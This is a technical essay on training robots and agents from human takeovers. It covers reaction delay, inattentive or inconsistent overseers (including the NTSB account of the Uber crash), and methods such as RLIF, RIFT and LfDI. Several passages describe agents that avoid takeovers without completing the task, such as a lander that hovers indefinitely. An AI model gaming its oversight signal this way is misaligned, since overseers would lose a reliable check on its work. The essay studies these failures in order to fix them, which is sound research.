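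Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, penalises both takeovers and departures from the agent's initial policy. If that policy already contains some knowledge of the task, the agent can keep that knowledge while removing the behaviour that triggers takeovers. Agents trained with RIFT learned to land, and they generally did better than those trained with RLIF when the overseer was tolerant. But all the overseers were simulated, and the method depends on a useful initial policy. When they started it from a policy trained only to avoid takeovers, the success rate barely changed.

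## When the takeover comes: delay, history and anticipation

RLIF and MILE treat a takeover as a response to the agent's current action. In practice, people react late, wait to see whether the agent recovers, or step in early because they expect trouble. A learner that attributes the takeover to the last action before it will often be wrong.

Suppose the robot on the raised path takes 20 steps per second and turns towards the edge at step 100. RLIF penalises the step just before the takeover:

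| Overseer | Takeover | Penalised step | What the robot is doing at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a second to react | Step 120 | 119 | Starting to turn back |
| Waits to see whether it recovers | Step 160 | 159 | Trying to turn back for the third time |
| Expects a mistake | Step 95 | 94 | Walking down the centre |

A critic can correct some of this, because temporal-difference learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.99, the turn at step 100 receives about −0.83 if the penalty comes at step 119, and −0.55 if it comes at step 159. But the steps in between are penalized more than the turn until the critic has trained on enough episodes to learn that turning back usually prevents a takeover. If the overseer takes over before the mistake happens, the log doesn't contain it.

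Delay also makes the gating function depend on history. A takeover is more likely after the robot has spent two seconds at the edge than after a tenth of a second, even in the same position. Pronovost and colleagues assume in their theory that only the current state and action matter, although their experiments include reaction delays.

### What a late takeover teaches

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) explain why late takeovers make weaker training data. For example, if an overseer takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on course. They used HG-DAgger to train policies on equal amounts of data from a simulated humanoid whose overseer stepped in after different delays. The policies earned average rewards of 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay.

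Delay in this experiment doesn't mean seconds. The simulated overseer adds up the agent's errors, $c$, over a window of recent steps and takes over when

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha.$$

With $w = 30$, an agent that makes an error of 0.1 on every step triggers a takeover on the 11th step if $\alpha = 1$ and on the 21st if $\alpha = 2$. If $\alpha = 4$, it never triggers one, because the errors in the window add up to at most 3. A high $\alpha$ could therefore describe either a slow overseer or a tolerant one, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

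Zhu and colleagues also saw delays when people supervised simulated driving. Some overseers didn't react in time. Others saw the car slowly going wrong but waited in case it recovered, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

### How far back to look

EIL handles delay by labelling a fixed number of agent steps before each takeover as bad. In the small-car experiments, Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps, a number they based on the car's planning, not on human reaction time. At every step, the controller compared 64 possible paths, each 15 steps or about 3 metres long, carried out the first command of the best one, and then planned again. By the time the car reached a bad state, it had typically been planning to go there for 15 steps, which is usually much longer than a person takes to react. Spencer and colleagues add that the number need not be exact, because a poor choice only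 makes EIL gradually more like HG-DAgger.

A 15-step window may still be too short for a slow overseer. Suppose one wrong action causes each takeover, and the delay between them is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30 steps. A 15-step window then misses the wrong action half the time, and EIL labels that action good enough. A 30-step window always contains the wrong action, along with 29 steps that may have been fine.

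Zhu and colleagues met this trade-off when testing EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking every step outside the bad window as good. They chose to mark steps as good only if they fell outside the 30-step window. Even then, EIL's policy drove faster than any other in their highway comparison and crashed or left the road every time. Zhu and colleagues think late takeovers caused EIL to overvalue risky driving.

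TAMER, an older method for learning from human feedback, instead spreads each rating over several earlier steps. A person rates the agent's behaviour as it acts. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that people need time to judge the behaviour and deliver the rating, so it is uncertain which step they meant. TAMER therefore assumes a probability distribution for the delay and uses it to set each step's share of the rating. If several ratings apply to the same step, it adds up their shares.

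*Deep TAMER* (2017), which extends the idea to neural networks, computes the weight for a step that lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$ and a rating given at time $t_f$ as

$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt.$$

It assumes that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. At 20 steps per second, a rating would apply to 76 steps with a weight of about 1.3% each, and the four most recent steps would get no weight.

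Engineers could spread the penalty for a takeover in the same way. However, this distribution is the same for every mistake, whereas an overseer might grab the wheel at once if a car heads for a wall but wait several seconds if a gripper fumbles. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) points out that TAMER also assumes feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. Takeover delays probably do, because overseers may come to trust a better agent and give it longer to recover.

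Another approach changes what the agent copies. *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (2019) uses a policy built around sub-goals, which Spencer and colleagues describe as a way to account for human reaction time. One level of such a policy chooses a sub-goal, such as a position to reach, and another chooses the actions that lead there. This can help because a sub-goal often stays correct for longer than an action. For example, an overseer who takes over at the edge of a path may have to steer sharply, which would have been wrong a second earlier, but returning to the centre would have been right at both moments. Sub-goals help less if the delay has changed where the robot needs to go, for instance because the robot has already knocked an object over.

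### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues ask overseers to judge their own delay afterwards, on a four-point scale:

| Label | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has made a minor mistake |
| 2 | The agent will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear opportunity |
| 3 | The episode will end in failure unless the overseer acts immediately |
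| 4 | The agent has crashed, or the overseer can't prevent it |

Their method, LfDI, treats the label as the threshold $\alpha$ and learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover should have a higher total cost than an untouched one, provided its threshold was at least as high. For example, a takeover at a threshold of 3 implies a total above 3, while an untouched stretch at a threshold of 2 has a total of at most 2. If the learned costs of the two stretches add up to $C_1$ and $C_2$, the model's probability that the first is worse is

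$$\frac{e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2}}.$$

Training raises this probability when the first stretch led to the takeover. Harmless actions also appear in stretches that don't lead to a takeover, so training should gradually assign the blame to actions that are common only before takeovers. The policy then learns to copy the overseer during takeovers and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

On a simulated highway, this worked much better than a fixed window:

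| Method | Distance travelled (simulator units) | Drives ending in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| LfDI, less accurate delay labels | 706 | 58% |
| LfDI, no extra unsupervised drives | 833 | 50% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |

The less accurate labels were the thresholds that Zhu and colleagues had asked overseers to aim for, not the overseers' own reports. Delay labels seem to carry useful information, but they weren't enough by themselves. LfDI also learned costs by adding random noise to the overseer's actions and treating the size of the noise as the cost, and without this step 99% of drives failed. LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger was also much smaller at a simulated intersection, where LfDI completed 51% of drives and failed 40%, while HG-DAgger completed 52% and failed 45%.

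### Evidence that people respond to lost progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues found very little difference in action values between takeovers and other steps, possibly because an overseer who waits to see whether the agent recovers is judging a stretch of behaviour. For every participant, however, the change in the state's value over the previous $k$ steps was lower before takeovers than elsewhere.

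They turned this into a gating function:

$$g = \begin{cases} p_{\text{high}} & \text{if } V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta, \\ p_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the value under the reference policy. They tried every $k$ from 1 to 32 and values of $\delta$ between −0.5 and 0.5. They scored each pair by how well it balanced precision (the share of predicted takeovers that were real) with recall (the share of real takeovers that it predicted). The best pair was $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$.

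Teegavarapu and colleagues describe takeovers as a response to stalled progress, but the fitted rule requires the value to fall. A robot that makes no progress for nine steps has a value change of 0, which is above the threshold. If a state $n$ steps from the goal is worth $0.99^n$, a robot 20 steps from the goal would have to end up about 41 steps away within nine steps to meet the threshold. A setback that large seems more like dropping an object than getting stuck. Some individual value curves do show takeovers after plateaus, so people may respond to both stalls and setbacks, but the rule mainly detects setbacks.

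On held-out data, it predicted takeovers better than a rule based on the agent's current action:

| Model of the overseer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value over nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Poor current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

In 1,000 steps, of which about 84 would be takeovers, the progress rule would flag about 290 steps, 51 of them correctly. The action rule would flag about 330, 38 of them correctly. Progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues also describe the data they used to tune the rule as held out. If the scores come from that same data, they are slightly inflated. Participants were also meant to step in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress, so the study protocol may have helped make progress the better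 predictor.

The rule was a better stand-in for people when comparing learning methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four participants supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, ranked the methods by final success, and then repeated the comparison with simulated overseers. The progress-based overseer produced the same ranking as the participants, while overseers that responded to poor actions or took over at random agreed with them less. The choice of overseer affected which methods looked good, with action-based takeovers favoring HG-DAgger and random ones favoring HIL-SERL.

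A random ranking of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly. But two of the six were versions of Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, and HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with the participants, so the order between HIL-SERL and RLIF means little. With only four people and two tasks, a new group could easily produce a different ranking. The results favour progress over the current action, but because Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't test MILE's probit model, they don't show that progress explains takeovers better than MILE does.

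### When parents take over

Parents face a similar decision when a child struggles with a task. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over* (2025), model a parent who doesn't know how likely the child is to succeed and lowers their estimate after each failed attempt. Waiting has a cost, $r_c$, but the parent values the child's own success, $r_{\text{success}}$, more than finishing the task for them, $r_{\text{takeover}}$. If $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of success on the next attempt, the best policy in this model is to take over once

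$$\hat p \times (r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{takeover}}) < r_c.$$

As an invented example, suppose the child's own success is worth 1 more than a takeover and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.15. A parent starts by estimating the child's chance of success at 1/2, as if they had already seen one success and one failure. The estimate falls to 1/3 after the next failure, then to 1/4. After the fifth failure it is 1/7, or about 0.14, which is below the penalty, so the parent takes over. A more doubtful parent, who starts as if they had seen one success and four failures, takes over after only two more. The last attempt needn't be any worse than the first, so it would be a mistake to blame it for the takeover.

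Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behavior of 60 parents whose 4- and 5-year-old children were putting on unfamiliar hockey clothes. Parents took over more often on the harder parts, and when they thought their child was less capable. They took over less often after reading a note that described dressing as a chance to learn. Difficulty affected takeovers mainly among parents who doubted their child's ability, as the model predicts.

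The study supports the idea that expectations and costs affect takeovers, but it tested how often parents stepped in, not when. Parents also rated their child's ability after the task, so what they had just seen may have influenced the ratings. If robot overseers behave similarly, a nine-step progress rule leaves out the expectations they formed during earlier attempts. Two overseers could see the same nine steps and respond differently because one had watched the robot fail repeatedly that morning.

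### Stepping in before the mistake

An overseer who expects trouble may take over while the agent's actions are still good, and EIL would then mark up to 15 good steps as bad. Ablett and colleagues say that overseers judge when the agent has reached a "point of no return", and that reaction time makes it hard to take over at the right moment. Their system, FIRE, pauses after predicting a failure to give the person time to decide. The software becomes less sensitive if the person disagrees with the prediction, and more sensitive if the person has to stop the robot because the software missed a failure. Pausing suits slow tasks in which the robot can safely stop, but not motorway driving.

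An early takeover also uses human effort on things the agent can already do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimelyDAgger* with a simulated robot that had to open a drawer, then grasp and place an object lying in an unfamiliar position. A simulated expert took over at one of six fixed times and finished the task. After training on the same number of expert actions, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had waited until step 80.

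The robot could reach for the drawer on its own, so much of the training data from immediate takeovers covered a skill it already had. Zhu and colleagues found that late takeovers are worse, but their humanoid was accumulating errors while its overseer waited. The best time to take over is probably just before the part that the agent can't do, which depends on the task and changes as the agent improves.

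Zhao and colleagues estimate that time from what happens after each takeover. Their robot asks for help when its policy's internal features differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover counts as late and the method lowers the threshold for asking. If there is no reversal and the expert's first actions closely match what the robot would have done, the takeover counts as early and the method raises the threshold. Engineers could apply the same checks to human-gated logs, as long as the agent keeps proposing actions during the takeover. A reversal isn't always a sign of delay, though, because overseers who follow the recover-then-correct rule back up on purpose.

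The method had the highest success in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot policy. One of the alternatives was human-gated collection, but Zhao and colleagues simulated the human with a rule that waited for a failure. The comparison therefore shows little about how well attentive people choose when to take over. Their method also did best on a real cable-insertion task, although the results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

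Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, base the request for help on progress, which a general-purpose model estimates from camera images and a written instruction. Two of them had previously developed MILE, which compares individual actions. Their new gate uses two windows:

- **75 steps:** the robot asks for help if estimated progress falls almost continuously and has dropped by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.
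- **225 steps:** the robot asks for help if estimated progress shows no upward trend.

The short window can detect a dropped object, and the long window can detect repeated failed grasps, which a nine-step rule with a negative threshold could miss. Using both windows generally detected failures earlier than using either alone. On one simulated task, the combined gate reached a balanced accuracy of 80% (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) after 21% of the maximum episode length, compared with 34% for the short window alone and 24% for the long window alone.

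On four real-robot tasks, two rounds of training with this gate raised average success from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger. Each task's success rate came from only 20 trials. The gate can also leave a robot repeating a failed grasp for several seconds, because it triggers a request for help only after a long plateau. This delay is easier to correct for than a person's, though, because the log can record which window triggered the request, which indicates how far back to look for the mistake.

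## What a step without a takeover shows

On the raised path, the overseer left 901 of 1,000 steps alone. It is tempting to count them all as approved. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that when an overseer chooses not to step in, the robot's actions were "already good enough". That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The overseer was watching.
2. They could see the problem, if there was one.
3. They judged it correctly.
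4. They thought stepping in was worth the effort.
5. They had time to step in.

EIL relies on all five, although it partly allows for the fifth by excluding the last few steps before a takeover. MILE replaces the fourth with an explicit penalty for effort and allows for some noise in the third. Neither method models an overseer who is looking elsewhere.

### Working out the odds

Suppose that 10% of the agent's steps are bad, and that an attentive overseer takes over on 90% of the bad steps and 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 steps, the overseer takes over on 90 of the 100 bad ones and 18 of the 900 good ones, which leaves 10 bad steps and 882 good ones untouched. The probability that a step is bad is therefore 1.1% (10/892) for an untouched step and 83% (90/108) for a step with a takeover.

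Suppose the same overseer watches only a random half of the steps. They take over on 45 bad steps and 9 good ones, leaving 55 bad steps and 891 good ones untouched. An untouched step now has a 5.8% chance of being bad (55/946), and 83% of takeovers are still on bad steps (45/54).

In general, let $b$ be the share of bad steps, $a$ the share of time the overseer watches, and $h$ and $f$ the rates at which they take over on bad and good steps while watching. Then

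$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{untouched}) = \frac{b(1-ah)}{b(1-ah) + (1-b)(1-af)}, \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid \text{takeover}) = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}.$$

The attention term $a$ cancels out of the second formula because an overseer can take over only while watching. The cancellation holds only if lapses in attention are unrelated to how well the agent is doing. If the overseer watched half of the good steps but only a quarter of the bad ones, the 83% would fall to 71%.

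When other premises fail, the evidence changes in different ways:

| Overseer | Takes over on bad steps | Takes over on good steps | Untouched steps that are bad | Takeovers that mark a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 2% | 1.1% | 83% |
| Looks away half the time | 45% | 1% | 5.8% | 83% |
| Can't see half of the problems | 45% | 2% | 5.9% | 71% |
| Reluctant to step in | 45% | 0.1% | 5.8% | 98% |
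| Poor judge | 70% | 20% | 4.0% | 28% |

An engineer who reviews only the takeovers will not notice that the overseer has stopped paying attention, because the takeovers look as well chosen as before. The takeover rate does fall, from 10.8% to 5.4%, but it would also fall if the agent had improved. If the rate had halved because the agent improved under an attentive overseer, however, the share of takeovers that mark bad steps would fall to about 64%, since needless takeovers would not have become rarer. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

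The calculation also treats each step separately, but lapses of attention usually last longer than one step. Suppose five steps in a row are either all bad or all good, and nobody takes over. The chance that all five were bad would be 0.6% if the overseer's attention varied independently from step to step. If the overseer either watched all five or missed all five, it would be 5.5%, only slightly lower than for a single step. A long stretch without a takeover can therefore be much weaker evidence that the steps were good than the number of steps suggests.

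### An overseer who looked away

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

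A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. At 20 steps per second, that look alone would add 530 steps without a takeover to a log, and they would be no evidence that the car was driving well.

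The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, a drop in performance when people monitor an automated system too little. It cites research that found this effect in many settings, including simulated industrial monitoring. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the company's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine runs, and that the word "complacency" wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind. On either account, attention is likely to fade when the automation usually works, so untouched steps are most common when they are least informative. Suppose an agent goes wrong on only 1% of steps, and 0.1% of untouched steps are bad when the overseer is fully attentive. If the overseer watches only a tenth of the time,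 that figure rises to 0.9%, and the lack of a takeover is almost no evidence that a step was good.

A record of where the overseer was looking would separate the untouched steps they watched from those they didn't. In the example with half attention, 1.1% of the first group and 10% of the second are bad, so the learner could ignore the second. Uber had the camera but, according to the NTSB, didn't supervise its operators adequately. An overseer can look at the road and still miss what is on it, so engineers could also plant harmless faults at unannounced moments and estimate $ah$ directly from the share the overseer catches.

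### When watching isn't enough

The Tempe crash also shows how the other premises can fail. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software couldn't predict her path. The operator's screen showed only the route and the car's movement. For several seconds, an attentive operator would have seen a car holding its lane at a steady speed, with no sign that the software was already failing.

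The pedestrian was also hard to notice at first, because the car was coming out of a curve. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It gave no warning during that second. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

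A learner could easily misread such a log. With EIL's window of 15 steps, at 20 steps per second, it would mark the last 0.75 seconds before the takeover as bad and the nearly five seconds of misclassification before that as good enough. If the operator had never touched the wheel, the learner would have had no takeover to count back from and would have needed to use the crash itself as a signal. Other errors end too quickly to trigger a takeover. If a gripper slips for a fifth of a second and then recovers, no human can step in in time, so brief errors will be overrepresented among the bad steps without a takeover.

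Uber's instructions weakened the evidence further. The company expected operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, not when the software made an error or misclassified an object. A step without a takeover was therefore "good enough" only in the sense that the car wasn't about to crash.

Effort can have a similar effect even without such a rule. In MILE's formula, suppose the overseer's intended action is better than the one they expect from the policy by 3 on a bad step and by 0 on a good one, and that 10% of steps are bad. When the effort of stepping in is set to 2, 1.8% of untouched steps are bad. When it is set to 4, 8.5% are. The share of takeovers that happen on bad steps also rises, from 80% to almost 100%. So when an overseer finds it tiring to take over, their few takeovers reliably mark bad steps, but the lack of a takeover is little evidence that a step was good.

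MILE's overseer decides whether to take over before seeing the robot's action, so a step without a takeover shows, at most, that the overseer expected an acceptable action. For example, if a car that normally drives well suddenly swerves, the overseer will not take over on the step where the swerve begins.

Overseers' judgement may also be unreliable, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the agent's actions were hardly better on untouched steps than on takeover steps. If that is typical, an untouched step gives almost no evidence that the agent's action at that step was good, although it may still suggest that the task had been going reasonably well over the last few seconds.

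### Silence from different trainers

Interpreting a step without a takeover is a special case of an older problem, interpreting a trainer who gives no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied people who taught a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, the dog ran towards one side of the screen, and the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

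Loftin and colleagues model the trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability $\mu_+$, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability $\mu_-$. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-.$$

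With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and a dog that is right half the time, the same silence can have opposite meanings:

| Trainer's habit | $\mu_+$ | $\mu_-$ | Chance that the action was wrong, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 86% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

In two studies with volunteers, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, mostly punished in only 6, and gave little feedback in 3. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups, where reward-only training is common. Paid online workers used both reward and punishment in 86% of sessions, but those who mostly rewarded still far outnumbered those who mostly punished.

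An overseer who can only take over resembles a trainer who mostly punishes, since neither responds to good behavior with praise. Their silence is therefore more likely to mean approval than silence from most of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers. But few people taught this way when they had a choice, and a learner can't assume that every overseer does so consistently, because trainers changed strategy halfway through about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study.

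A learner can estimate the trainer's habits instead of assuming them. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL first learns the correct action in some situations from explicit feedback. It then estimates how often the trainer was silent after correct and wrong actions in those situations, and uses these rates to interpret silence elsewhere. I-SABL learned a completely correct policy in half of its sessions, and in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. The two were about equally fast at getting three-quarters of the policy right, which is expected if I-SABL needs explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. Only 26 people completed a session in this comparison, and the task was much simpler than robot control because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared.

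Other methods decide in advance what a lack of feedback means. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that most systems that detect errors from a person's brain signals treat the absence of an error signal as positive feedback or as no feedback. For language models, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a prompt that lists a user simply moving on to the next stage as a sign of approval. Such assumptions can become wrong during training. In the TAMER experiments in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, trainers gave more feedback at first and then much less, which could mean that the agent had improved or that the trainers had tired of teaching it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that instructions can also change the kind of feedback people give,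 and that learning depends critically on whether the algorithm assumes the right kind.

The agent can also ask the human for explicit approval. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an agent in an unfamiliar situation pauses and offers the human two actions. The human can choose one, answer "either" if both are equally good, or answer "neither" if both are too dangerous. The probability of asking is $p^n$ after $n$ earlier questions in the same local situation, so after five questions it is 3% with $p = 0.5$ and 95% with $p = 0.99$. Frye and Feige tested this in small grid worlds with a simulated human who always answered correctly. A robot arm that moves 20 times a second couldn't ask about every step, but it could ask afterwards about a random sample of the steps where the human didn't take over.

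### Avoiding every takeover without doing the task

If all five premises hold, the overseer found every step without a takeover acceptable. An agent can still combine acceptable steps into a useless episode. Pronovost and colleagues use geometry to explain why.

They describe a policy by the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

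If we treat these shares as coordinates, every policy becomes a point. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces like a cube but usually in many more dimensions. If the overseer takes over with probability $g(s,a)$, the takeover rate is

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, g(s,a).$$

The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies with the lowest rate lie on one face of the polytope. That face may be a single corner, an edge or much larger.

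In a simplified version of the raised path, the robot can walk to the goal along the centre, stand still at the start or walk along the edge, and the overseer takes over only at the edge. The first two policies, and any mixture of them, have a takeover rate of zero. The overseer's behaviour therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer walking to the goal over standing still, or the reverse.

The lunar lander that never lands is on such a face because hovering avoided takeovers as well as a gentle landing did, but it is at the low-reward end. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. If the difference is small, any policy that avoids takeovers is nearly as good as the best one on the face, but if it is large, such a policy may be much worse.

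No fixed rule for choosing a point on the face can work for every task. Whichever policy the rule selects, the face contains another that spends a different amount of time on some action, and some possible reward makes that other policy better, so the agent needs information from a source other than the takeovers.

RIFT gets this information from the agent's initial policy, or prior policy, $\pi_0$. It maximises

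$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(-g(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of action probabilities are, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the prior policy. When $\omega$ is very small, avoiding takeovers comes first, and the prior policy determines the choice among the policies that remain. Pronovost and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to removing every action that triggers a takeover or can lead to an unavoidable one, and then using $\ln \pi_0(a \mid s)$ as a reward, plus a bonus for varying the choice of actions. RLIF keeps only the bonus, so it does not rank the remaining actions.

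Suppose the prior policy walks forward with probability 0.6, stands still with probability 0.1 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.3. If we treat this as a single decision, RIFT removes the drift and rescales the other two probabilities, so the robot walks forward 86% of the time. RLIF would choose between walking forward and standing still with equal probability.

The exact solution to RIFT's objective never has a higher takeover rate than the prior policy, and it has a lower one unless the prior policy is already on the face. This guarantee does not cover task completion.

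### How RIFT copes with an unreliable overseer

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods on the lunar lander with a simulated overseer who could only stop the episode. By default, the overseer stopped the lander when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. They then made the overseer late, inattentive or too quick to step in:

| Overseer | RLIF success | RIFT success |
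|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule exactly | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stops the lander 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 60% of the steps that call for a stop | 56% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops about 90% of good episodes | 67% | 91% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good episodes | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results often varied between runs by about 20 percentage points either way, so small differences within its column mean little. RIFT's advantage is clear in every row except the last.

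Missed stops do less harm than needless ones. If the overseer misses a fraction $p$ of the steps that call for a stop, the average penalty on those steps shrinks from 1 to $1 - p$, but good steps still have no penalty, so with enough data the agent can still tell the two kinds of step apart. A needless stop also ends the episode, so the agent never sees what would have come next.

When Pronovost and colleagues counted a stop as the true end of the episode, with no further return, the agent learned to avoid stops even though the takeover penalty was zero, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore treat a stop as an interruption.

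RIFT also did better than RLIF on a simulated two-legged walker and a running robot. RLIF's runner bounced and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster. In another lander test, the overseer's rule sometimes excluded the expert's way of landing. RIFT then found a slower approach that neither the expert nor the prior policy had used, and its lander sometimes circled back for a second attempt after a miss.

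The prior policy doesn't fill every gap. When the overseer's rule concerned only the lander's horizontal motion, some of RIFT's landers crashed into the ground, which the rule did nothing to discourage. Training also took 2.5 million steps, or about 35 hours of continuous flight at 20 steps per second, far more than a person could supervise.

The simulated overseer's inattention was also unusually easy to learn from. The overseer missed each step independently, so even at a 99% miss rate, a mistake that lasted 100 steps had a 63% chance of triggering a stop. A person who looks away misses many steps in a row. If these lapses come at random times, the agent should still get some penalties for each kind of mistake. But if the overseer always looks away on the same quiet stretch of road, the agent is never penalised for mistakes there, however much data that overseer provides.

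## Overseers who step in at different points

The examples so far mostly involve one overseer whose habits stay the same. A log that combines several people's supervision, or one person's over several months, can mislead a learner even if every takeover in it was reasonable.

Suppose two overseers each watch the robot make 100 visits to the edge of the path. One takes over on 90 visits and the other on 50. The success rate is 92% in the first log and 60% in the second, although the robot alone would succeed 20% of the time in both. Pooling the logs gives 76%, which is wrong for the robot alone and for the robot under either overseer.

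### Stable differences, drift and chance

Some people step in earlier than others whatever they are watching. How much this distorts pooled data depends on which situations each person watched. If both overseers see the same mix of situations, the pooled figures are at least an average over the two. But suppose the paths are identical, and the strict overseer always works on path A and the lenient one on path B. The difference between the overseers will then appear in the data as a difference between the paths. A critic that learns from successes will value the edge at 0.92 on path A and 0.60 on path B, so its agent will prefer A. RLIF, which penalises the step before each takeover, will give the edge an expected penalty of 0.9 on path A and 0.5 on path B, so its agent will prefer B.

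The strict overseer also made 90 of the 140 takeovers at the edge, so an agent that copies takeovers will mostly copy that person's way of recovering. The lenient overseer supplies 50 of the 60 untouched steps there. A learner that treats untouched steps as approved therefore gets most of its approved steps at the edge from that one person.

One person's threshold can also drift as they get tired, learn the job or come to trust the agent. Suppose an overseer goes from taking over on 90% of edge visits to 50%, while the robot stays the same. Successes per 100 visits fall from 92 to 60. The robot would seem to be improving if judged by takeovers, but getting worse if judged by successes. In a real project the agent changes over the same weeks, so dates in the log can't separate changes in the overseer from changes in the agent.

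The same person may step in on one occasion and not on another, in nearly identical states. If these variations are independent of everything else, they mainly increase the amount of data the learner needs. In RLIF's model, an overseer steps in with probability $\beta$ on bad steps and $1-\beta$ on good ones, and the proof by Luo and colleagues only requires $\beta$ to be above 0.5. With $\beta = 0.6$, bad steps still get the larger average penalty, but the learner needs about 100 times as many visits as with $\beta = 0.95$ to tell good and bad steps apart equally reliably. The steps that a lenient or erratic overseer lets pass are also useful because they show how the robot copes alone.

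Pooling logs from different overseers can make stable differences between them look like chance. In a state where the robot fails 40% of the time, a strict overseer might always take over and a lenient one never. If the log doesn't record who was watching, their decisions look like those of one person choosing at random. A model fitted to the pooled log would overestimate the noise in people's decisions and miss that each overseer has a sharp threshold.

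### Twenty-seven people watching the same robot

Ordinary logs make it hard to compare overseers, because each takeover changes what the robot does next. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* avoids this problem by showing 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel networks. Participants stepped in by placing a waypoint, a map position for the robot to drive to, which is a milder intervention than taking the controls. They could do this once per scenario, and doing so stopped the recording. Each scenario contained a planned failure, and the reference time for stepping in was ten seconds after the robot got stuck.

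The participants were staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in AI or robotics but had never used this simulator, and five were experienced. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than either other group, and their timing varied less. The other two groups waited until closer to the reference time.

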